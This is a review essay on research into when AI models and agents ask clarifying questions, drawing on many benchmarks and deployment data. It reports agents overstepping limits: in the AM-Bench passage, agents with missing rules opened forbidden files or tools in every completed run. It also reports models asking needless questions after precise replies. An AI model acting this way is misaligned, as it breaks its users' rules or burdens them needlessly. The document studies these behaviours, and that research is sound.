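The respondents were also more dependable than people are. In the logic and biology tasks, a program always chose the reply that left the most possibilities open while staying consistent with the rules. This made it less helpful than a cooperative user, but it never got a fact wrong or stopped partway through. In medicine, a language model replied from a prepared list of facts, and about 7% of the 200 replies the researchers checked were clearly wrong.

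MT-InfoSeek also treats every question as equally easy to answer, and does not penalize GPT-5 for the extra ones it asks. One of the medical procedures, for pelvic pain, uses how long the patient has been in pain, a pregnancy test and the findings of a laparoscopy. The patient needs only a few seconds to say how long the pain has lasted, but a laparoscopy is surgery.

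## Whether answers improve after the model asks

A question is useful only if the model gives a better answer once it has the reply. Measuring the improvement takes three scores on the same requests: one when the model answers without asking, one when it answers after asking, and one when it has all the information from the start. If a model gets 40% right without asking, 60% after asking and 90% with complete requests, asking has recovered 20 of the 50 points lost to missing information, or 40%.

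Models ask about different requests from the ones they answer at once, so comparing replies that include a question with replies that don't is misleading. Suppose a model answers 80 clear requests at once and gets 72 right (90%). It asks about 20 vague ones and gets 12 right (60%), but it would have got only 6 right by guessing. The comparison makes asking look harmful, although asking doubled the number of right answers to the vague requests. If a model asks mainly about gaps that are easy to fix, the comparison can instead make asking look more helpful than it is.

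### How much of the loss asking recovers

Some experiments described earlier have all three scores, or close to it. In Toles and colleagues' trivia test, GPT-4o's questions recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. In the REVOIR test with Llama 3.1 8B, the loss is the gap between the model's score when it answers at once and its score when it rewords the correct answer. With REVOIR's smallest word budget, the model recovered 34% of this gap, and with the best method, a vote over 20 samples, it recovered 55%. These shares are probably a little low, because a model told what the user meant would still have to find the answer.

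Asking can recover nearly all the accuracy lost to missing information in an artificial setting, where the model picks from a list of facts and the replies are always right. On Huang and colleagues' logic problems with three missing facts, GPT-5 recovered about 95% of the lost accuracy, assuming that guessing scores 50% and a model with all the facts would score 100%. Gemini 3 Flash, which often stopped asking too early, recovered 35%.

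Simulated users can also make a poor question look good. In Toles and colleagues' test, repeating the trivia problem to the simulated user recovered more than half as much performance as asking GPT-4o's questions did. A real person would probably be annoyed by the repetition rather than supply the missing information.

### Two versions of the same document

*Follow-Up Questions Improve Generative AI Output and User Experience* (Tix, 2024) tested the effect of questions on people's own writing tasks. Each participant asked for a short document, such as an email or a cover letter, and answered three questions that a language model wrote about the request. The software then produced one version from the request alone and another from the request and the answers, without telling participants which was which.

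*Better Results Through Ambiguity Resolution*, by Tix and Binsted, also describes a pilot study with eight participants that used GPT-3.5. Participants rated the version written with their answers slightly closer to what they had hoped for than the version written without them (4.46 out of 5, against 4.08), but they rated the two almost equally useful and gave them the same score for quality. They saw little point in questions about simple facts, such as the name of an organization, because the other version left a blank that they could fill in themselves. They also liked some of the ideas that the model invented when it had less information, whereas the version with answers sometimes repeated their own words back to them.

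Tix then changed the prompts to produce more thought-provoking questions and let participants see both documents before choosing. In the full study, 65 people judged 71 pairs of documents written by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Gemini. They could then give further instructions to revise both versions, and did so for 36 pairs.

| Judgment | Version with answers | Version without | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
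| Better overall, first drafts | 41 | 25 | 5 |
| More useful, first drafts | 40 | 22 | 9 |
| Better overall, after revision | 18 | 13 | 5 |
| More useful, after revision | 13 | 12 | 11 |

In 58% of the pairs, participants preferred the version that used their answers, and in 35% they preferred the one that ignored them. Tix reports the preference in first drafts as statistically significant, but the evidence is a little weaker than that suggests. If participants were equally likely to prefer either version, a split at least as uneven as 41 to 25 would occur about 6% of the time (two-sided test).

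After revision, the two versions were about equally useful. This fits the earlier point that asking helps less when the user can easily correct the answer, although the people who chose to revise may have had the most to fix. With GPT-4's documents, however, participants still preferred the version that used their replies after revising it. Tix thinks GPT-4 made better use of the replies than the weaker models did, because participants found those models' questions just as thought-provoking.

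Most participants were willing to answer questions. Of the 65, 55 said they would answer follow-up questions if this led to better results, 49 said the questions had made them think of something new, and 39 disagreed that answering was annoying. One complained that the version without answers had made up a detail: "I never said it was a costume party." These figures probably overstate how well people received the questions. People abandoned 14 of the 89 sessions, and anyone who got tired of answering is likely to be among them. It is also easy to agree to answer questions on the condition that the results improve.

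The study can't show how much of the loss the questions recovered, because nobody wrote a request that was complete from the start. The software also gave the model different background instructions for the two versions, which may explain some of the difference.

### People check less after answering questions

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment, found that an assistant's questions can make people less careful with its answer. The experiment randomly divided 180 people into two groups, and everyone used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or having a smart lock installed. For one group, the assistant first asked two questions about preferences, such as whether the person wanted to install the lock themselves. For the other group, it answered immediately.

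Each person saw three answers that the researchers had prepared, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task. For example, one answer was a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the deadline was one week. The information needed to spot these errors was on the screen.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
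| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Pointed out the flaw | 38% | 30% |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance, but the others are statistically significant. People who had answered questions were also more satisfied and felt better understood, but didn't report more trust in the assistant. A developer who measured only satisfaction would conclude that the questions had helped and miss that people were accepting more bad answers.

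People were more likely to miss a flaw in the part of the decision that a question had covered. They accepted 60% of answers with a flaw there and 43% of answers with a flaw elsewhere. Perhaps they assumed that the assistant had taken care of anything it had asked about. But the smart-lock question was about who would install the lock, and a reply to it doesn't ensure that the lock arrives on time.

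Part of the effect may come from answers that suited people better, because people may have had less reason to look closely at an answer they liked. Each decision had three parts with two options each. Without questions, the software chose every option at random, so an answer matched all three of a person's preferences only one time in eight. With two questions, it matched all three half the time. In practice, good questions always lead to answers that suit people better, so the distinction matters more for explaining the result than for predicting what users will do.

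The planted flaws were also relatively easy to find. In a pilot with 21 people, six noticed a broken requirement and only one noticed a factual error that contradicted a source. If an assistant asks good questions and then gets a fact wrong, people may therefore be less likely to notice the error than this experiment suggests.

### Details that arrive one message at a time

When a model asks for a missing detail, the detail arrives in a later message instead of in the original request. Models often do worse when they have to put a task together from several messages.

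Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured this with 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. They split each of 600 complete requests into short pieces. In one math problem, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. The user adds in later messages that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. The correct answer is five hours, but a model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably give three.

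Each model received the request in its original form, as a list of pieces in a single message, or one piece per message. On average, scores were 39% lower with one piece per message than with the original request. Scores with the list were 95% of those with the original, so the rewording explains little of the loss. These are GPT-4.1's scores out of 100.

| Task | Original request | All pieces in one list | One piece per message |
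|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Writing database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Writing commands for other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captioning tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Math problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summarizing documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The models became much less consistent. Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times and compared good runs (90th percentile) with bad ones (10th percentile). Good runs scored about 16% lower than with the original request, and the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. So the same model with the same information could solve a problem in one conversation and fail it in the next. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

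The researchers suggest four reasons. Models give a full answer too early and fill the gaps with assumptions. They then build on that first answer instead of starting again, so later answers grow longer. They give too little weight to messages in the middle of the conversation. Their replies are also wordy, which adds more assumptions that the models can later treat as something the user said.

The evidence for the first reason is weaker than it looks. In the code and math tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model first tried to answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. But the simulation ends as soon as the model gives a right answer. If the researchers divided each conversation by its actual length, any conversation in which the first try was right would fall into the last group, and every conversation in the first group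 would contain at least one wrong answer. Some of the difference would then come from how they sorted the conversations.

This experiment also didn't test asking directly. The simulated user revealed another piece in every message whether or not the model had asked for it, and in four of the six tasks the models usually tried to answer straight away. The results are therefore mostly evidence about models that answer first and get the missing details later. The earlier arithmetic for stated assumptions depends on a corrected answer being as good as one that was right the first time. Corrected answers from these models were often worse, which is a reason to ask before answering when the task is complicated.

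### Starting again with a complete request

Repeating the information helps only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93.0 on the original requests and 59.1 when the user gave one piece of information per message. When the user then restated everything in a final message, it scored 76.6, which closed about half of the gap. It scored 90.9 when given the same pieces in a new conversation, where its earlier answers were no longer in the context, so those answers seem to cause much of the loss.

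The conference version of the paper, by Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), adds that warning the model to expect an incomplete request raised scores by only about 1%. It advises users who are not making progress to have the model collect all their requirements into one instruction and paste that into a new chat. The software around a model could do the same after the model asks clarifying questions, by combining the request and the replies before the model answers.

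*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) reports that a similar method, in which a second model turns the user's messages into explicit instructions before the main model receives them, significantly reduces the loss. The paper argues that the models are capable enough and fail because they misjudge what the user intends. The good scores with a single list support the claim that the models are capable enough.

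Misjudging the user's intent probably explains only part of this. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on conversations in which the user withdrew or replaced earlier instructions. The models produced fewer fully correct solutions than when they got the final version of the task in one message. They did better when given a correct statement of what the user now wanted, but still worse than with a single message.

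Newer models have improved a little. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the six tasks with models from GPT-5 onward and found a 33% loss in accuracy, down from 39%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. *Found in Conversation* (2026) concludes from experiments with five models that training can remove most of the loss when the only problem is that details arrive late.

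Laban and colleagues think their simulation understates the problem, because real users misunderstand things, give up, or never supply the last detail. The scoring was also generous, since a model could make an attempt after every message and got credit for its best one. But few people give out their requirements one at a time over five or more messages. A test of two models showed large losses even with only two messages, but it used unusually complicated requests.

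### Vague, contradictory and unhelpful replies

The simulated users in most of these experiments know what they want and say so clearly. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested what models do when the reply to a question is less helpful. It paired 1,020 ambiguous requests with six types of reply: precise, vague, off-topic, contradictory, factually wrong, and a refusal to say more. The model then had to either answer or ask again. By the test's rules, it should answer after a precise reply or a refusal and ask again after the other four. The table shows how often four of the ten models made the expected choice.

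| Model | Precise reply (answer) | Vague reply (ask again) | Contradictory reply (ask again) | Refusal (answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 94.8% | 91.9% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.2% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 40.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96.6% | 36.5% | 42.4% | 72.9% |

The small Qwen model tended to answer too early, as Luo and colleagues conclude models do in general, but Claude and Gemini mostly asked too many questions. Claude asked another question 63% of the time after a precise reply, and Gemini did so 85% of the time after the user had declined to say more. Models hardly ask at all in ordinary use, and they probably asked more here because the test offered asking as one of two choices. Models that ask readily may also keep asking when they should answer.

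Some of those extra questions may have been reasonable. If a user says "Help me write a report" and then names the topic, the model still doesn't know the length or the audience. The expected choice came from the type of reply, and nobody checked every conversation to see whether the model had enough information.

The paper also reports that models get worse as a conversation goes on, with o3's score falling from 71.8% on the first choice to 46.1% on the second. The second score seems to count only conversations in which both choices were right, because o3 made the expected second choice 64.2% of the time, and 71.8% of 64.2% is 46.1%. A score calculated this way would fall even if the model were equally good at each step.

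ClarifyMT-Bench scores only the decision to ask or answer, so it doesn't show how much a user's vague or contradictory reply harms the final answer. Factually wrong replies are the most worrying. If the model asks for a child's weight to make a dose safer and the parent misremembers it, the model will calculate the dose from a wrong number, and the parent may be less inclined to question the result.

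### Medical questions

Asking is likely to help in the fever-medicine example. If the model lacks only the child's weight and the parent knows it, one reply can make the answer as good as if the prompt had included it. Diagnosis is harder, because the model has to work out which of many possible facts matter, and the patient may not know them.

The contribution of the questions is also hard to measure. As Huang and colleagues point out, a model can get most cases in the medical test MediQ right without asking anything. Suppose such a model scores 65% without asking and 75% after a series of questions. The questions account for only 10 points of the final score. If complete information would have brought the model to 95%, the questions recovered a third of the 30 points lost to missing information.

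A model can score well from the first few symptoms alone by choosing the most likely explanation, which will be right for most patients. Patients with less common conditions most need the model to ask questions, but they have little weight in an average over all patients, so a high score doesn't mean that the missing facts are unimportant.

A model can have all the facts it needs and still reach the wrong conclusion. In Huang and colleagues' medical test, GPT-5-mini sometimes collected everything it needed and then gave the wrong recommendation. Asking more questions wouldn't have helped in those conversations.

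Models seem to do worse in longer medical conversations too. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real patients' questions and their follow-ups. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Claude Haiku began at 72.3 and had lost 25 points by the third question. These scores are for different questions, though, and the follow-ups may be harder. A fair test would also give the model the same follow-up in a single message, along with everything the patient had said so far.

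## Agents that act on incomplete instructions

Suppose a user tells an agent to "send the Harlow invoice to the client". The agent can find some missing facts without asking anyone by searching the user's files. But if there are two Harlow invoices and it picks the wrong one, it may also mark that invoice as sent and schedule a payment reminder for it, carrying the mistake into later steps. The email also can't be taken back once it is sent. When a chatbot misreads a question, it usually just gives a bad answer, which the user can ignore.

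### Facts an agent can find and facts only the user has

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles a purchase for a manager. A missing specification may be in the records of earlier orders, or only the manager may know it. A coding agent may likewise find the intended behavior of a program in its tests. But if nobody has written down whether an online shop's coupon and loyalty discount can be combined, the agent has to ask.

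An agent wastes the user's time when it asks about something it could look up. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave coding agents bug reports with details removed and had a simulated user answer the agents' questions. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and then asked about four questions per report. Qwen 3 Coder asked immediately, partly about details that were in the code, and needed six questions to get about the same amount of information.

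An agent wastes time when it searches for something only the user knows. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with DiscoBench, a set of 211 research questions, mostly in Chinese, that take several steps to answer. The researchers altered one to three steps in each question so that, for example, a description fits several people or a ranking has no stated criterion. Searching then turns up several candidates or none, and a simulated user has the missing clue.

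The best of eleven models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% of the questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.7 got 57.0% of the individual steps right but only 39.8% of the questions, because one wrong step can make the final answer wrong. The questions had 2.2 altered steps on average, yet no model averaged more than 0.84 requests for clarification. When the prompt warned of possible ambiguity, ten models requested clarification roughly twice as often, but their average accuracy rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%.

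The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* reports that agents that searched and then asked succeeded at 93.4% of the ambiguous steps, compared with 56.5% for those that guessed directly. If the steps were independent, an agent would get through three of them 81% of the time by asking and 18% by guessing. Agents that searched repeatedly and then guessed succeeded only 51.9% of the time. Agents probably search more when a step is hard, so the lower rate doesn't show that extra searching does harm.

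### When nobody answers

*AM-Bench*, published in October 2026, measures what agents do when their instructions are ambiguous or incomplete and they can't get clarification. It has 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio. Each task has a complete version and six versions in which the goal, the context or the rules are ambiguous or missing. The goal is what the agent should produce, the context includes the inputs and sources it needs, and the rules cover what it may do and which data it may open.

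The researchers paired five models (two versions of DeepSeek V4, two of GPT-5.6, and GLM-5.3) with four harnesses. A harness is the software that assembles an agent's context and runs its tools. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded if the agent finished the intended task and followed all the original rules, including any that the instructions left out.

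| Instructions | Finished | Kept to the rules | Succeeded | Estimated success if questions had been answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Rules ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
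| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When the instructions left out the goal, agents mostly failed to produce what the user wanted. One such task named an input file but didn't say what to do with it. An agent that stopped and asked did the right thing, but the run still counted as a failure because no one replied.

Missing rules are more worrying because the work looks finished. When rules were missing, agents completed 77.5% of runs, slightly more than with complete instructions, and broke a rule in every run they completed. When they were given the rules, they followed them 98.7% of the time, so the violations came from the missing information.

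The zero probably overstates how often this would happen in ordinary use. The researchers gave the agents access to forbidden tools and edited both the requests and the tool descriptions. In one scheduling task with ambiguous rules, the description presented tools for reading user profiles as resources for submitting the work. That wording gives an agent some reason to treat the tools as permitted.

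The estimates in the table imply that agents asked in about 5% of runs when a rule was missing, compared with about 30% when the goal was missing. A likely reason is that a missing rule, unlike a missing goal, doesn't get in the way of the work. The forbidden file opens normally, and nothing in the context indicates that anyone objects. To ask, the agent would have to recognize that people make rules about actions such as reading a file of passwords.

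The last column is an estimate because the agents' questions got no replies. For each run, the researchers calculated

estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

where C is 1 if the agent asked for clarification and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is how often the same model and harness succeeded at that task with complete instructions. Runs with a question therefore get the score they would have had with nothing missing. This is generous, since a user who is asked about the file format may not think to mention the rules. Even so, estimated success with missing rules is only 3.2%, because so few agents asked.

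Results depended on the harness as well as the model. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked for more information in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete instructions, while agents in the other three harnesses averaged between 8.5% and 10.7%. Switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised the average success rate of the larger DeepSeek model by 8.6 percentage points and lowered that of GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.1. The two GPT models succeeded most often with complete instructions and least often, on average, with incomplete ones. A company that chooses an agent by its results with complete instructions may therefore get one that does poorly when instructions are incomplete.

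### When a user can answer

For *LHAW* (February 2026), Scale AI took tasks from three existing agent tests and removed one or two pieces of information from each, producing 285 incomplete variants. Agents attempted these with and without a tool for questioning a simulated user, who knew what was missing and replied.

These are the results for four of the five models on 100 variants from MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use. A task counts as solved if at least one of three runs succeeds.

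| Model | Complete task | Incomplete, no user | Incomplete, with user | Share of loss recovered | Runs in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 58% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 55% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 43% | 50% |

The agents recovered about half of the lost performance. The true share may be higher, because Scale picked only tasks that Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had already solved at least once. This guaranteed their 100% score on the complete tasks. They would probably score a little lower on a fresh attempt, which would make the loss smaller.

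Results on the other two tests were more mixed. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of code repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and its score rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and gained nothing, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace, no model gained more than about 7 points, although GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs.

*LHAW* concludes that GPT-5.2 asks too much and the Gemini models ask too little. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 asked more often than Sonnet and asked more questions each time, though both gained 32 points. But GPT-5.2 gained the most on the code repairs, where the other models rarely asked. Whether it asks too much depends on how much its questions burden the user, which *LHAW* didn't measure.

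Scale tested whether agents ask fewer questions when interrupting the user is more disruptive. It told Sonnet either that the user was waiting to help or that the user was a busy executive who should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. With the patient user, Sonnet asked 266 questions over 300 runs, and the replies raised its average progress through the tasks by 25.6 points. With the executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. It kept about two-thirds of the benefit with fewer than half as many questions, which suggests that it dropped the less useful ones first.

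*Ambig-SWE* also shows how much the prompt matters. It shortened 500 bug reports and required agents to ask questions before fixing the bugs. The answers raised the number of bugs fixed by up to 74%, and the best models fixed about 80% as many as they did with the full reports.

When asking was optional, most models were bad at judging when to do it. The agents received a mixture of full and shortened reports and were told they could ask if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask on 44% of the shortened reports and asked needlessly on 8% of the full ones. When the prompt described questions as critical to success, these rates fell to 18% and 3%. With the same prompt, Llama 3.1 70B asked questions on 93% of the full reports, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked any.

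### Which details a coding agent needs most

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which missing details do the most harm in software tasks. They sorted the contents of bug reports into six categories, removed up to three categories at a time and had an agent work from 700 of the resulting reports. Its success rate fell from 43.8% with the full reports to 23.7% with the incomplete ones.

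They then measured each category's importance with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. A category's Shapley value is the average change in the predicted chance of success when that category is added to different combinations of the others. The table gives each category's share of the total and the share of GPT-5's questions about it.

| Missing information | Example | Share of importance | Share of GPT-5's questions |
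|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | The error message | 34.0% | 10.2% |
| Implementation details | Which functions to change | 18.4% | 16.4% |
| Version and environment | The Python version | 16.3% | 19.5% |
| Steps to reproduce | The command that triggers the bug | 14.3% | 30.2% |
| Expected behavior | The correct return value | 10.5% | 21.5% |
| External references | The contents of a dead link | 6.5% | 2.2% |

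An error message often shows where in the code a program failed, which would explain why it helps so much. The ranking is tentative, though, because the margins of error overlap. The paper also argues that the details people omit most often aren't the most important ones, but its text and table are inconsistent. The text gives expected behavior as the most frequently missing category, at 65% of reports, while the table gives error information. If the table is right, people most often leave out the information the agent needs most.

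A relevant question helps only if the user can answer it, and few people who report a bug could say in what order the program's internal components run. Only about 37% of GPT-5's questions were about information that was in the full report but missing from the short one. Real users may be able to answer a larger share, since they often know more than they wrote down.

Asking more questions didn't reliably lead to more fixed bugs. In a comparison on 250 reports, the agent fixed 22.4% of the bugs with no questions and 41.6% with the full reports. It fixed 36.8% when a small model trained to ask relevant, answerable questions asked an average of 3.0 per report, and 35.6% when GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1. The difference between the two is three bugs and could easily be chance, but the small model asked the user far fewer questions.

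### How late an answer can come

Scale's summary of *LHAW* suggests one reason why asking doesn't restore full performance: missing information can cause further failures once the agent has started work. If so, an early answer should be worth more than a late one. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, describe this with a simple bound:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

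V(t) is the value of an answer that arrives at time t, and C(t), the agent's commitment, is the share of its work by then that depends on the missing fact. If that share is half, the answer is worth at most half of what it would have been worth at the start.

To test this, the researchers took 84 of *LHAW*'s variants and removed the agents' ability to ask questions. They then supplied the missing information at a set point in the run, as if the user had just remembered it. The table shows how often at least one of three runs succeeded.

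| Missing information | Given from the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

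On MCP-Atlas, an answer about the goal lost most of its value between 10% and 30% of the way through a task. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point comes after the first action or two, and the agent needed to know the goal before it did much.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs, such as which file to use, stays useful until about halfway through a task. The evidence from MCP-Atlas is thin, because an answer at halfway scored only 3 points higher than no answer, and each score rests on about 28 combinations of model and task. In the code repairs, an answer at the 90% point still raised success by 25 points for goals and 12 for inputs, which contradicts their claim that an answer after the halfway point is worse than none. The bound assumes that an agent can't undo its work, but a coding agent can rewrite a file, which may be why late answers still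 helped.

The researchers also let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each on TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The timing of an answer about the goal made no clear difference on TheAgentCompany, because the agents mostly failed even with complete instructions. On MCP-Atlas, either point would be too late to ask about the goal.

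### Several agents and one person

A person who runs several agents has to divide their attention among the agents' questions. Wang and colleagues analyzed this with a mathematical model in October 2026. In each period, an agent can search the records for its missing fact or do work that doesn't need it, and it can also submit a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question per period.

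Each failed search makes the next one less promising. If the records contain the fact with probability p, and a search finds it with probability α when it is there, then after k failures the chance that the next search succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chance that a search finds the fact is 30% at first, 21% after one failure and 14% after two. Suppose each search has a penalty of 0.1, and finding the fact has an average benefit of 3 because the person doesn't have to answer and the task isn't delayed. An agent that is waiting for a reply should keep searching as long as the chance of success is above 3.3%, so it should stop after five failures.

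An agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner. In the purchasing example, an agent that still has to calculate the suppliers' total costs should ask the manager about the delivery deadline right away and calculate while it waits. An agent with nothing else to do should check the old orders before asking the manager. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses people's time.

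When several agents have questions for the same person, which question the person should answer first can depend on the other agents. In one example, agent A has an urgent task and a 75% chance of finding the fact it needs in the records, while agent B has a less urgent task and a 10% chance. If these are the only two agents, the person should answer A first. If a third agent has a question that only the person can answer, the person should answer B first, because A will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for the third agent.

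Wang and colleagues propose a method that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, it cut costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with simple rules such as always asking. They also tested it with real language-model agents choosing suppliers. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, the method's costs were 11.2% lower than those of a version that ignored the competition for the person's attention. That result comes from ten sets of tasks, and the saving varied widely between them.

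In this model, agents never act on a guess, and every answer they get is correct. Real agents guess often, as the tests above show, so the savings apply only to agents that already know what they are missing and wait until they have it.

### How often deployed agents ask

All of these tests use artificial gaps, and most use simulated users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has data from real use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Across 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to a blog post by the software company Cosmic, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted in 7.1%.

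When Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so to clarify a vague or incomplete request only 13% of the time. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to ask for passwords or access (12%) and to get approval (11%). Claude itself sorted the stops into these categories, and Anthropic couldn't check the conversations by hand for privacy reasons.

The data don't show whether Claude Code asked when it should have, and Anthropic notes that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Users most often interrupted it to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In at least some of these cases, the agent had presumably gone ahead without information it needed.

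Users also check less beforehand as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who have had 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, but an interruption can come too late to stop an action that can't be undone.

Irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, seem to be rare. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, about 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a task with a hundred actions would include about one on average, although they are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work. An agent that checked its assumptions with the user just before each irreversible action would rarely interrupt most users.

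## Teaching models to ask

Models rarely ask questions unprompted, partly because training and tests have mostly rewarded answers. Developers can try to change this with a better prompt or by training models on the results of their questions.

### Prompting a model to ask

CLAM, the method from 2022, gives the model a separate prompt for each step. Kuhn and colleagues showed GPT-3 five example questions labeled as ambiguous or not, then a new question, and measured the probability that it would label the new one ambiguous. If the probability was low, the model answered. Otherwise, the software added a line saying that the bot needed to ask a clarifying question, and the model wrote one. It then answered using the whole conversation.

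The test used 200 pairs of trivia questions. In each pair, one question was complete, such as "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?", and the other had a detail removed ("Where in England was she born?"). A second language model, which could see the complete question, played the user. GPT-3 got 34% right by default, 38% when prompted to ask about ambiguous questions, and 55% with CLAM.

But GPT-3 also got 54% right when the software made it ask about every question. Always asking looks nearly as good as CLAM if needless questions aren't penalized, so Kuhn and colleagues also calculated a score that penalizes them. In this score, a right answer to a clear question earned less than a full point if the model had asked first. Always asking scored 48 when such an answer earned 0.8 points and 40 when it earned 0.5, while CLAM scored 54 in both cases.

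Later prompts have often made models ask about everything. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) tried a prompt that has the model first reason about whether a question is ambiguous. With this prompt, versions of Gemma and Llama 3 never answered directly. In *Ambig-SWE*, a prompt that stressed the importance of questions had much the same effect on Llama 3.1 70B.

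In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) conclude that prompting alone isn't enough. They tested Qwen2.5 7B on PACIFIC, a collection of questions about financial tables. One prompt, FATA, produced a question every time because it requires the model to ask first. The ReAct result is more informative because that prompt lets the model choose. With ReAct, the model asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones.

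The questions can also be too vague to help. In one example, the user wanted to know a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table gave figures for 2018 and 2019. The prompted model asked "Could you provide more context?", the simulated user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. A model the researchers had trained asked "Which period are you asking about?", learned that it was 2019 and answered correctly. The comparison is a little harsh on the prompted model, because the simulated user had instructions to push back on vague questions, whereas a real person might have mentioned the year.

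Asking more often doesn't solve this problem. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), a test with ambiguous programming requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions than most models, but many of its questions missed the main ambiguities.

### Scoring clear and unclear requests together

A test that contains only unclear requests can't detect needless questions. On PACIFIC, the right decision is to ask about an ambiguous question and to answer a clear one. The table shows how often Qwen2.5 7B made the right decision.

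| Strategy | Right on ambiguous questions | Right on clear questions | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask (FATA) | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Never ask | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Let the model choose (ReAct) | 32.9% | 59.0% | 46.0% |

A model that always asks gets a perfect score on ambiguous questions, so a test also needs clear ones. Even then, overall accuracy can mislead if one kind is much more common. Only 16% of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous, so a model that never asked would be right about 84% of the time. Averaging a model's accuracy on ambiguous questions with its accuracy on clear ones gives 50% for always asking and for never asking. When Qwen chose whether to ask, it scored slightly below 50% on this measure, which is slightly worse than random guessing.

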